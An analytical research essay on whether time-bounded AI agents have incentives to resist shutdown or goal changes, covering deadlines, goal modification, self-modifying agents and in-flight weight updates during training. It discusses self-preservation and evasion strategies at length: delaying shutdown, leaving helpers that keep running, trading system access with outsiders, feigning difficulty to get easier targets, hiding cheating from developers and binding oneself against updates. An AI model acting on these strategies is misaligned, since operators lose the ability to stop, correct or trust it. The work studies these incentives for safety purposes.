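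Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubted that this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when it had an unusually large amount to gain. Thorstad answers that we would need to train this dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that Thornley has not shown it would be. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that often disobeys its owner but won't eat them.

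This is a good objection to the first theorem, but the third doesn't use the assumption that Thorstad attacks. If the coding agent minds disobeying people, and disobedience lowers its utility at the step where it disobeys, the third theorem's assumptions can all still hold, and then its conclusion does too. But the agent would also have to give up that utility to resist, and six hours of database work may not be worth that much to it. If the agent minds disobeying but its utilities don't reflect this, it won't be indifferent between two futures with the same utility at every step, so Pareto Indifference fails. Treating the request as evidence doesn't affect the theorem either, because it changes which future the agent expects but not how it ranks futures. Thorstad's objection therefore gives reason to think that some real agents would rarely find the trade worthwhile, but it doesn't refute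 the third theorem.

The reply has a further limit when applied to an agent with a deadline. Thorstad asks whether agents would refuse to stop when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. Almost any agent with decent goals would have an overwhelming reason to stop then, but the coding agent has no such reason when its operators want to move it to another project at hour four.

A conditional preference of this kind is also limited because it takes effect only once someone has made a request. Thornley's agent makes its sacrifice at step 1 to avoid a shutdown at step 2. At hour one, nobody has asked the coding agent for anything, and it could act to prevent anyone from asking. Thorstad would count that as a failure, because his definition of the problem also forbids agents to prevent requests. But the expanded model doesn't cover this case, because in it the request comes before the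 agent acts. Ruling this out would require the agent to respect wishes that people haven't yet expressed.

A deadline does help with one of Thornley's doubts about training. If the coding agent can earn at most 1 point an hour, it can gain at most 6 points by interfering at hour four, so a dislike of interfering that outweighs 6 points is strong enough. No fixed strength of dislike would be enough if the agent's possible gains had no limit. The deadline doesn't address the worry that the agent will dislike only the methods of interfering it encountered in training. Thornley prefers to build agents that violate Completeness, though Thorstad objects to the resulting loss in performance.

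### Delay is enough

The fact-finding agent is shut down in both of its possible futures, but it gives up 50 facts to delay the shutdown from step 2 to step 3. For an agent with a deadline, delaying shutdown until the deadline is as good as preventing it.

The coding agent gains 1 point for each hour it holds out after hour four, so a six-hour delay saves its whole stake. For an agent with 1,000 hours left at the same rate, that delay would save only 0.6% of its stake, so it has much more reason to look for a permanent solution. Saklakov's agent, which could run forever, accepts a loss to remove human control permanently. The coding agent would do the same only if it had to give up no more than it would for a temporary measure.

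An agent that only has to hold out until a deadline has little reason to prefer the most dangerous kinds of resistance, which is mostly good news. But holding out for six hours may be much easier than holding out forever. So although the agent has little to gain by resisting, it may also need to do or give up little to succeed.

If the agent is rewarded only when it finishes, a delay is worth nothing unless it lasts until then. A short delay near the end can therefore be worth a lot, because holding out for the last half hour gets the agent all 10 points instead of none.

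One ordinary way to hold out is to finish before the change arrives. Suppose an end-only agent can do the job carefully in ten hours with a 95% chance of success, or rush it in four hours with a 60% chance. If the operators will stop it just after hour four with probability p, the careful approach is worth 9.5 × (1 − p) points and the rushed one 6, so rushing is better when p is above about 37%. This isn't resistance in the sense used here, because the agent doesn't interfere with the change. It can still harm the operators, who may get a worse database because the agent rushed to finish before a possible intervention, even if they never intervene.

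The agent could also ask for an extension. If an end-only agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the operators will let it finish, it gains 3 points on average just by sending a message. An honest request leaves the decision with the operators, who can weigh things the agent's goal leaves out. They should keep track of the total time they grant, though, because six one-hour extensions can get the agent to its deadline just as cancelling the shutdown would.

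The agent can also protect its goal by leaving a helper to finish the job. Like the engineers who could take over its files, a helper gives the agent less to lose from being shut down, and the agent would accept the shutdown if the helper were good enough.

Operators would welcome some helpers, such as clear notes for the engineers who take over. But a program that carries on with the job after the operators believe they have stopped it defeats the purpose of the shutdown. Carey and Everitt's definition deals with this by counting any agents the system has created as part of the system.

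### Trade with agents that last longer

A time-bounded agent doesn't care what happens after its deadline, so it loses nothing by promising future resources to others. Critics of the shutdown timer have pointed out that other agents may be willing to trade for those resources. A laundry robot with ten minutes to work could create a second AI that lasts for years and gathers resources, and promise those resources to someone who will help with the folding now. The robot would then have a reason to do something with lasting effects, even though it still cares only about the next ten minutes.

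The coding agent could trade in the same way for help in holding out after hour four. It might offer an outsider lasting access to the company's systems, and it would lose nothing it cares about as long as the access mattered only after hour ten. The outsider would have reason to doubt a promise of later access, since the agent won't care about keeping it once the deadline has passed. The outsider would probably demand the access before helping, so the agent would have to hand it over while still working.

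The timer's defenders accept that a timer can't remove reasons to seek long-term power that come from the agent's surroundings, though they think it avoids creating new ones. A goal of imitating people raises a similar difficulty, because people make long-term plans and a good imitator might make them too. Even without a long-lived trading partner, a series of agents with short, overlapping episodes could trade with one another so that the group pursued long-term power, although no member cared about the long term.

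### Successors without a deadline

An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents has no automatic reason to give the new version or the new agents its own deadline. The coding agent doesn't care what its helper does after hour ten, so it will prefer a helper with an open-ended goal if that helper is easier to build or works slightly better before hour ten.

A small incentive can therefore produce a much larger one. The coding agent may have only 10 points to lose at hour four. But if it leaves behind a program with the goal of keeping the database working indefinitely, that program will have an incentive to keep itself running with no time limit.

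If the designers count a successor as the agent still running, the penalty for running past the deadline gives the agent a strong reason to build only successors that will stop on time. If they count only the original program, the penalty has no effect on successors. Another suggestion is to combine the timer with *satisficing*, in which an agent looks for a result that is good enough and then stops trying to improve it. Such an agent might avoid turning itself into an open-ended optimiser, because that would make it harder to shut down reliably. This was proposed as a guess, and a satisficing agent could still choose an open-ended helper if that was good enough.

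### Doubt about whether time is up

An agent may not be sure that its deadline has passed. Suppose the coding agent has an ordinary deadline, with no penalty for running over. Its clock reads hour eleven, but it thinks there is a 5% chance that the clock is fast and the true time is hour nine. If the agent is end-only, it should act exactly as it would if it knew the time was hour nine, so if it would resist at hour nine, it would also resist now. In the other 95% of cases, the deadline has passed and nothing the agent does, including resisting, affects its goal. The 5% therefore multiplies both sides of the decision rule and cancels out.

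The shutdown timer reverses the effect of this doubt, so an uncertain agent stops early. If the agent gets 1 point a minute and loses 60,000 points for running over, it should stop as soon as it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance that another minute would take it past the limit.

The penalty might also lead an agent that can't be sure it will really shut down to try to keep some control over events afterward, to make certain that it stays off. The timer's defenders first answered that the guarantee already assumes some policy that stops with certainty, and an agent with that option doesn't need such control. But perhaps nothing in the real world is certain, since even a cosmic ray can cause a computer error.

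Their second answer is to keep the penalty, C × T, moderate, where T is 600 minutes. If the chance that stopping fails is one in a million and C is 100, the expected penalty is 0.06 points, less than the agent earns in four seconds. It would hardly be worth building a successor to remove a risk that small. If C were one million, the expected penalty would be 600 points, as much as the agent could earn in the whole job. A designer who raises C to get a firmer guarantee therefore also gives the agent more reason to guard against failing to stop.

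This answer didn't fully satisfy critics, because it assumes that the agent must give something up to take extra precautions. An agent that finished its task half a day early would have nothing else to do, and might pursue even a tiny improvement in its expected score. One suggestion was that the agent should use as little energy as possible once it has achieved the best score it can, but nobody has worked this out in detail.

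Critics also asked whether an agent might run forever looking for a time machine to go back and improve its past score. The penalty addresses this because a better past could add at most T points, while running past the deadline subtracts C × T.

Doubt about its own ability to stop can also make the agent more willing to let the operators stop it. At minute 240 it has up to 360 points left to earn. Write r for the chance that it would fail to stop by itself at the deadline, and suppose that a shutdown by the operators is sure to work. Its stake is then

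360 − 60,000 × r.

When r is above 0.6%, this is negative, and the agent would be better off if the operators shut it down at hour four.

### Longer jobs

An agent with a deadline has less reason to resist than one with an unlimited future, because it has less to lose and less time to act. If taking over anything important requires at least a day of preparation, a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry has no reason to begin, but an agent with a month would have time.

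The laundry robot's precaution shows how much the length of the job matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 point an hour and can spend its first two hours making itself secure against shutdown. Let p be the chance that someone would otherwise shut it down at the end of those two hours. In a job of T hours, the precaution pays if

p > 2/(T − 2).

The precaution is never worth taking in a four-hour job. It is worth taking in a ten-hour job if the chance of shutdown is above 25%, in a 40-hour job if the chance is above 5.3%, and in a job that runs continuously for 30 days if the chance is above 0.28%. The threshold falls because a longer job gives the agent more to protect with the same precaution.

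Carlsmith makes a similar point about models trained on month-long episodes. A model that seeks reward only within its episode would have an incentive to join an effort to seize control of the reward process if it would pay off within the month. But a month is still a much shorter horizon than a trillion years.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements of how long the tasks that AI agents can do are (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

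Like Cotra's 12-hour estimate, these lengths refer to human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then finds the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. Human time roughly indicates how much work would be lost in an interruption, but the agent would have to hold out only for its own running time. An agent that does a week of human work in three hours may have a lot to lose and need a delay of only three hours to save it.

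The exact figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

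Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, agents in ordinary use have much less at stake than the headline figure suggests. But task lengths at OpenAI were growing, though more slowly than extrapolated.

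Carlsmith also suspects that training on long episodes makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend past the episode, and so past its deadline, because it gets more practice thinking about distant consequences. He is unsure how to justify the broader intuition that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

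A developer who wants an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year can't practically run thousands of year-long training episodes. The developer might instead use short episodes and reward actions that look likely to raise profit later. If that works, the agent will have learned to care about results that arrive after its training episode has ended, so the end of the episode will no longer be its deadline.

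## When the goal is changed and the agent keeps running

At hour four, the coding agent's operators may replace its instructions instead of switching it off, so that it spends the last six hours on something else. Its stake in avoiding the change is still the value of carrying on minus the value of what happens after the change, but that second value now depends on whether the changed agent serves the old goal, ignores it or works against it.

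Suppose the agent's goal is to have as many customer records as possible in the new database at hour ten, and each hour of work adds 1 point. At hour four, continuing with this goal is worth 6 more points. If new instructions add some documentation to the job and leave the agent 90% as useful to its old goal, it will produce 5.4 points, so its stake in avoiding the change is 0.6 points. If the instructions move it to another project, it produces nothing for the old goal and its stake is 6, the same as for a shutdown. If they tell it to restore the old system, it may also undo three hours of earlier work. The changed agent then contributes −3 points, and the stake is 6 − (−3) = 9.

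The stake exceeds 6 in the last case because the goal counts what is in the database at the deadline. An agent that wants reward and has already collected 4 points keeps those points even if someone reverses the work.

With the earlier figures, the agent gives up 2 points to raise its chance of preventing a change by 0.5, so it resists only when it would lose more than 4 points from the change. It would lose 6 points from a shutdown, so it would accept any change that left it more than a third as useful to the old goal. It would lose 9 points if it were ordered to restore the old system, so it would give up more to prevent that order than to prevent a shutdown. If those were the only two possibilities, it would ask the operators to switch it off.

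Some changes benefit the old goal. If an update doubles the agent's speed but diverts 40% of its effort elsewhere, the database gets 7.2 points of work in six hours, which is 1.2 more than if the agent refused the update.

Unlike a shutdown, a goal modification leaves behind an agent that may resist the next change. If the operators want to restore the old instructions five hours later, the agent has five hours of work on its new goal to lose.

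### A large change of goal with a small stake

The stake depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes before hour ten, not on how much its goal changes. If the operators rewrite the agent so that from next month it will care only about selling advertising, but until then it will work on the database exactly as before, its stake is zero even though its goal is almost entirely different. If they instead change one character in the name of the destination, and the agent spends six hours filling the wrong database, its stake is the full 6 points, although its goal has barely changed.

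Something like the advertising example could happen to a trained model. An on-episode reward seeker acts to get reward on its current job, while another model might act to get reward for every copy of itself, on later jobs as well. In 2026, AI safety researchers argued that a model could drift from the narrower aim to the wider one fairly easily, because both aims are about reward and differ only in how much of it counts. They also argued that the on-episode reward seeker may not resist this drift, because a slight shift towards the wider aim barely changes what the model does on the current episode, and so barely affects its reward there. If the coding agent began to spend 1% of its time leaving useful notes for later copies, it would lose 0.06 points by hour ten, far less than the 2 points it would give up to prevent the change.

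But the model that results from this drift is more dangerous, because its goal is reward on many future jobs. It would lose that reward if its developers withdrew it, so it has a reason to hide bad behaviour from them and to cooperate with other copies of itself.

The argument assumes that the two aims lead to nearly the same actions, but some kinds of training would make those actions differ. Suppose that after each job the developers question the model in a separate episode and reward it for admitting to any cheating. A model that cares about later jobs might hide a trick so that it can use it again, and would then earn less reward for its answers. Training would discourage the wider aim in that case, and an on-episode reward seeker would lose more reward by drifting towards it. The same is true when several copies share a project and each earns reward only for its own part, because a model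 with the wider aim would neglect its part to help the others. How easily a model drifts may therefore depend on how much its training episodes interact.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The calculations so far assume that the agent judges every change by the goal it has when the change arrives. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. In their model, each of the agent's actions has two parts. It does something in the world, and it chooses the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Every utility function gives between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent discounts later steps. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

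- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current utility function, and predicts its later actions as if it will go on choosing them as it does now.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its current utility function, but predicts what its changed self will actually do.

Imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

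The hedonistic agent types the command that changes its scoring function, because no future can be worth more than one that scores 1 at every step. It then has no reason to play well, though it might still try to stop anyone from changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case its only goal would be to survive and keep receiving its new scores, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

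The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes to its goal because it doesn't take into account that they will affect how it plays. It values two plans with the same moves on the board equally, even if one includes the command that changes its goal. It won't seek out such a change, but it may make one by accident, or damage its own hardware.

The realistic agent does not use the command, because it foresees that its changed self would play badly, which is a loss by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The agent can still accept harmless modifications, such as code that reaches the same decisions faster.

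Under the theorem, Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their final goals holds only if the agent understands how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current goal. Otherwise, the agent may allow its goal to be changed.

The model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and it lets the agent make any change at any time. It doesn't directly cover operators who replace an agent's instructions, but Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its badly chosen utility function, for the same reason that it refuses to alter that function. The model also has no deadline, but the same reasoning would apply to a realistic coding agent until hour ten.

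### Planning around a change or ignoring it

The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) deals with finite episodes and with changes that people make. It describes a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between +1 and −1.

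A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it sets both rewards to +1 and then collects everything. The two alternatives both score the future by the agent's current reward function, but they differ in how they predict the agent's later actions.

One agent takes the coming change into account when it plans. It foresees that a correction would make it collect diamonds, which are worth nothing to it now, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other ignores the change and plans as if it will follow its present reward function to the end. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the squares, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the user intended.

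Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal an agent that plans around changes can have for its reward function is to preserve it, while an agent that ignores changes has no such goal. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the function. These assumptions can fail. For example, if other people can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that plans around changes also assumes that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, that agent might change the function to see how the user reacts.

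A two-step version of the coding job, with step 1 as the first four hours and step 2 as the last six, shows how the two agents differ. The operators will change the agent's goal between the steps, and the changed agent will do nothing for the old goal. In step 1, the agent can work steadily, spend half its time blocking the change, or take the old billing system apart first. Taking the system apart earns nothing in step 1 but would allow a better result, worth 11 points, in step 2.

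| Choice in step 1 | Points in step 1 | Points in step 2 if the goal stays the same | Value to an agent that plans around the change | Value to an agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work steadily | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Block the change, then work | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Take the old system apart first | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The agent that takes the goal change into account when planning blocks it. If the agent ignores the change, it doesn't resist, which is what the operators want, but it takes the old billing system apart and hasn't finished the work when its goal changes at hour four. It then moves on to something else, leaving the company with a billing system in pieces. By its old goal it has earned nothing, when it could have earned 4 points by working steadily.

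An agent that ignores future changes to its goal makes inconsistent plans. It starts things that only make sense if it can finish them, then abandons or reverses them after the change. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, has to clear them out to make room for diamonds. The operators can reduce the waste by making the change when little is half finished, but the agent won't help them find such a moment.

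Learning algorithms can also fail to account for interference. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, when an agent's chosen actions are sometimes overridden. In the version relevant here, Sarsa learns how good an action is partly from the action that actually follows it, even if that action was an override. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will always follow, so overrides don't affect what it eventually learns.

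In one test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. The trained Q-learning agents left the switch alone, and the Sarsa agents disabled it. In another test, a bottle of whisky stood on the agent's path. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. The Q-learning agents drank the whisky, and the Sarsa agents avoided it. The Q-learning agents ignored anything that would interfere with their later actions, so they tolerated interruption but also failed to protect themselves from damage.

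Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes avoid this trade-off by having the algorithm treat the whisky's effects as part of how the world works and interruptions as overrides. That requires the designer to know in advance which disturbances the agent should guard against. These tests changed the agents' actions, not their goals, so they are only indirect evidence about goal modification. But Everitt and colleagues suggest that changes to goals work similarly, and that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes to their reward function.

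### The present objective or the future reward

The standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid seeks reward, whatever the reward is for. The other two agents pursue the outcome that their current function describes, so they can react to the same change in the opposite way.

Suppose that at hour four the operators move the coding agent to writing status reports, which earn it 1.5 points an hour. If the agent wants the database finished, it loses 6 points. If it wants reward, it will now earn 9 points by hour ten instead of 6, so its stake is −3 and it welcomes the change. If the reports earned it only half a point an hour, it would get 3 points instead of 6, and its stake would be 3.

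An agent that pursues reward may also try to get its target changed to an easier one. If the operators lower the target whenever the agent seems stuck, it has a reason to seem stuck. Once it has the easier target, it has a reason to keep it until the deadline. Operators who see an agent accept an easier target therefore can't conclude that it would accept a harder one.

A new scoring rule doesn't change the goal of an on-episode reward seeker, which still wants reward and only has to earn it in another way. Retraining the agent to care about accurate reports for their own sake does change its goal. It would judge that retraining by how much reward its changed self would collect before the deadline, so it would lose nothing if accurate reports earned just as much.

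Philosophers have also asked whether rationality requires an agent to keep its present goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it doesn't. Suppose an agent gives up a goal, which then goes unachieved. By the time of the failure, the agent no longer has the goal, so it never failed to take the necessary means to a goal it had at the time.

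*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives an example, simplified here, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it. The paper had anticipated this objection. In the discussion, its defender added that an agent could look ahead using its present goal and still regard the failure as irrelevant, since it would no longer have the goal when the failure came.

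Marian's two-day job has the same structure as the coding agent's ten-hour one. If the agent's goal is that the records be in the new database at hour ten, the critic seems right, because allowing the change leads to a worse result by the goal the agent has at hour four. The defence works for an agent that cares about a goal only while it has that goal. Such an agent is possible and can be rational, so whether a real system protects its goal depends on which kind of agent its developers built.

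Another participant in the discussion expected developers mostly to build agents that judge the future by their present values, partly because people do this and current AI systems seem to do it somewhat too. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow found that decision theory supports a weaker claim, that even an agent with randomly picked desires has some bias towards preserving them. But we can infer little about any particular agent from a bias across all possible desires, especially about one whose desires will expire at hour ten.

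### Many small updates

Operators can also change an agent a little at a time. Suppose ten small updates arrive in sequence just after hour four, and each makes the agent 10 percentage points less useful to its original goal. By that goal, each update has a stake of 0.6, and the ten together have a stake of 6. An agent that resists only when the stake is above 4 would resist a single update with a stake of 6, but it would accept all ten small updates if it considered them one at a time.

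An agent can treat a series of small updates as one large change only if it expects the whole series and has a way to stop it with one effort. An agent that ignores coming changes never expects the series. If an agent must give up 2 points for each update it tries to block, and each attempt gains it only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points on average, it does better to accept them all, even if it knows exactly where they lead. But if giving up 2 points once would raise its chance of stopping the whole series by 0.5, it gains 3 points on average and should resist the first update because of the ones that would follow.

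Even an agent that could stop the series of updates later may no longer want to, because each update changes the goal it uses to judge the next one. Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he will still be very peaceful and can give the money to charity. At first, he is willing to take at most five pills. But after five, he is only 95% as reluctant as the original Gandhi, and he is comfortable going down to 90%. If every version of him is willing to go 5% further, he ends up a murderer.

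Gandhi takes the pills because each one comes with money. An update can appeal to an agent in a similar way if it makes the agent better at its work. Suppose each of the ten updates increases the coding agent's speed by a quarter of its original speed, but moves another tenth of its effort, and of what it cares about, from the database to a new project. After three updates, the agent works at 1.75 times its original speed and spends 70% of its effort on the database, which earns 1.225 points an hour by the original goal. That is the maximum, so the original agent would like to stop there. The rate falls back to 1 point an hour after six updates and to zero after ten.

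After three updates, however, the agent gives the database a weight of 70% and the new project 30%. Under these weights, the best place to stop is after seven updates. After seven, the weights are 30% and 70%, and the agent is willing to take all ten. The original agent loses all 6 of its remaining points, and the agent making the decision never wants to stop at the update it has just reached.

Alexander's remedy is to choose a boundary in advance and make it binding. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Taking the sixth pill would then mean giving up his only boundary, which is a much bigger decision than whether to take one more pill. The coding agent could do something similar at hour four by arranging for a fourth update to ruin something its later self will still value. Operators would have good reason to worry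 about this, since the agent would be restricting their control while it still welcomed their updates.

Any agent that people update often benefits from tolerating small changes. An agent that guarded its goal against every small change would get little else done, and training that rewards finished work would tend to select against it. But a small adjustment to a model's parameters can sometimes change its behaviour a lot, so an agent that judged updates by how much they changed its parameters could badly misjudge how much they would affect its goal.

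A deadline makes it less likely that small updates will add up to a reason to resist. If an update makes the coding agent 1% less useful at hour four, the agent loses 0.06 points. With 1,000 hours left, it would lose 10 points, enough on its own to justify resistance. Spacing the updates out helps too. If the operators send one of the original ten updates each hour from hour four, only six arrive before the deadline, and the later ones affect only the last few hours. Together they lose the agent 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.1 points, so it has no reason to resist even if it foresees them all and could block them with one effort.

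## Updates that arrive during an episode, and what training teaches

The coding agent's operators step in by hand at hour four. During training, a model's parameters also change automatically, hundreds or thousands of times. In the simplest kind of training, all of these changes happen between episodes. The model works through a batch of jobs with its parameters fixed, a program scores the results and adjusts the parameters, and then the next batch begins. If developers trained the coding agent this way, each adjustment would come after hour ten of one job and before the start of the next. An on-episode reward seeker would have no reason to resist the adjustment, because its deadline would already have passed.

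Much of the large-scale training of language models no longer works like this. Developers often replace a model's parameters, or weights, while the model is partway through a job, which engineers call an *in-flight weight update*. The update may count as a goal modification, since it takes effect before the deadline and leaves the agent running. It is the fullest form of asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps working while a separate program trains it. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the asynchronous approach as "becoming a mainstream paradigm" for language models.

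### How a job continues under new parameters

Developers made the change to save time. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some jobs take far more of them than others. If every job in a batch has to finish before training can continue, processors that finish early sit idle. One team training an open model found that the average attempt took 14,628 tokens, while the longest took about 32,000. Waiting for the longest would have wasted up to 54% of the computing power the team used to generate text.

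A common workaround is to collect a larger set of attempts and make several adjustments from it. By the last adjustment, the data come from an outdated version of the model, and learning suffers. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, found that they could make 32 adjustments per set, but that training broke down at 64. Their alternative works as follows:

1. One group of processors runs the model on its jobs, while another group trains it. Neither waits for the other to finish.
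2. Finished attempts go into a queue. The training program takes a batch from the queue and makes one adjustment.
3. It sends the new parameters to the processors running the model, which pause briefly to load them.
4. Each unfinished attempt continues from its next token under the new parameters. The text so far stays as it was, and so do the stored calculations that the old parameters produced from it.

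Several versions of the model therefore contribute to one long attempt. Some tokens were more than 50,000 training samples old when the training program used them. With 1,024 samples per adjustment, that is a gap of nearly 50 versions.

On 128 graphics processors, a model learning to solve mathematics problems reached the same reward about twice as fast as with the older method at 32 adjustments per set, though the older method's speed was partly estimated from smaller runs. Researchers had already used the basic idea in video games. The 2019 system SEED RL changed the parameters partway through an episode, whereas its 2018 predecessor, IMPALA, kept them fixed for the whole episode.

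Other developers soon adopted the method for language models. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) used it in *INTELLECT-3* to train a 106-billion-parameter model on up to 512 processors, and considered it critical for training on long attempts. Their system interrupts the model as soon as new parameters are ready, and discards any attempt that too many versions of the model have worked on. The team with the 14,628-token average reported up to four times the throughput on the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy. After this and other software improvements, a training run that had taken about 15 days took six.

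Two reports from 2026 describe updating the parameters of tool-using agents while they are in the middle of a task. In Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), the processors pause together, load the new parameters, and resume their pending work. Some of the jobs are terminal tasks that can last an hour and 100 rounds of interaction. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a stricter sequence, in which a controller stops accepting new requests, interrupts the model, and waits until all computation with the old parameters has stopped. It then installs the new parameters and accepts requests again. If an agent is halfway through a job, the new version continues from its existing messages and tool results.

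### Would a model have a reason to resist?

None of these reports tests whether a model would resist an update that arrives during an episode, so any answer is an inference from how the systems work. A model has an incentive to resist only if it expects the update, its score depends on what it does after the update, and it can influence the update.

The procedures don't require anyone to tell the model that its parameters have changed, and it would have trouble working this out from its own text. Piché and colleagues found that text written by a series of versions was very similar to what the newest version would have written alone. But the methods are public, so a model that has read about them and recognises that it is in training could still expect updates in general. One team reported an update roughly every 1,000 seconds. At that pace, there would be three or four during an hour-long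 task.

**A score that depends on what comes after.** The published designs clearly meet this condition because they give reward only at the end, so the whole score is still undecided when an update arrives. In *Motif 3*, a terminal task earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no partial credit. Bai and colleagues likewise give no reward until the final token.

After an update, the new version continues the job, so the model loses only as much as the new version would score below the old one. Training aims to raise reward, so the new version should usually score higher, and an on-episode reward seeker should welcome the update.

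It should also be tiny. In one *PipelineRL* experiment, the share of test problems the model solved rose from 31.6% to 84.6% over 6.2 million samples. At 4,096 samples per update, that is about 1,500 updates, each raising the chance of success by an average of 0.035 percentage points. If success were worth 10 points, the average stake would be about −0.0035. Some updates will make the model worse at its current task, but probably not by much.

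A model that wants something other than reward could lose something with each update, because training may be pushing it away from its goal. But as with the operators' small updates at hour four, these losses are so small that they are unlikely to add up to a reason to resist before the deadline. A model whose goal extends past the episode has much more to lose from training, but it would have that reason to resist even if every update came between episodes.

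When an update interrupts a job, the *Xing4* system doesn't assign a final reward at that point or train on the unfinished part. If it instead ended the job and scored whatever was there, an end-only agent would get zero for nine hours of good work, and would have a strong reason to avoid being interrupted. Under the *Xing4* rule, a pause by itself loses the agent nothing. But the agent's score still depends on what the new version does, because the job continues and receives its reward at the end.

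Rules about old data complicate this. The INTELLECT-3 system discards attempts that span too many versions of the model, and Motif's discards those more than one adjustment old. It isn't clear whether a reward seeker would count a discarded attempt as a loss. If it did, it could lose all 10 points when one update too many arrived, so it would have a reason to finish before reaching the limit. But training makes no correction from a discarded attempt, so it never directly penalises the model for being slow.

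Influencing the update is the hardest condition for a model to meet. A separate program determines when to install new parameters, without input from the model. The model also can't change the update's content through what it does on its current job, because the training program calculates the update from attempts that have already finished.

Copies of the model work on other jobs at the same time, about 3,000 of them in the *PipelineRL* experiments. If they all reasoned alike, they could together affect the updates that reached them. But each copy would have to give up reward on its own job, and an on-episode reward seeker has no reason to do that to block updates that help it.

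Because in-flight updates don't wait for attempts to finish, they remove one way a model could influence its training. Under the older method, the next update waits for the slowest attempt, so a model could delay it by continuing to write until it reached the length limit.

So updates that arrive during an episode probably give an on-episode reward seeker little or no reason to resist, mainly because they tend to help it and it can't do much about them. This conclusion depends on the model being unable to tamper with the training system.

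It may not hold for agents already working for customers. The published designs are for training, but operators could easily update an agent mid-job in ordinary use too, because the record of its job is stored outside its parameters and a newer version could pick it up. The operators might then announce the change in advance. The new version might be worse at the current job, since nobody trained it specifically for that job. And an agent with access to email could try to change the operators' minds.

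### Learning from being interrupted

A trained agent may resist interruption even if it never reasons about what it would lose. If interruptions during training lower its reward, and some of its actions make interruptions less likely, training can reinforce those actions. Whether this happens depends on the learning method.

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied how to design agents that learn neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. In their set-up, people interrupt the agent by replacing its action with another. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that starts below 1, so that the agent also learns what happens when nobody interferes. The probability rises towards 1 over time, so that the agent eventually obeys every interruption.

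*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. A learning method has *safe interruptibility* if an agent that people keep interrupting still learns, in the long run, the behaviour that would earn the most reward if the interruptions stopped for good. Such an agent doesn't learn to work around interruptions, because that wouldn't earn it any extra reward in a world without them. Q-learning has this property as long as the agent explores enough, but standard Sarsa doesn't.

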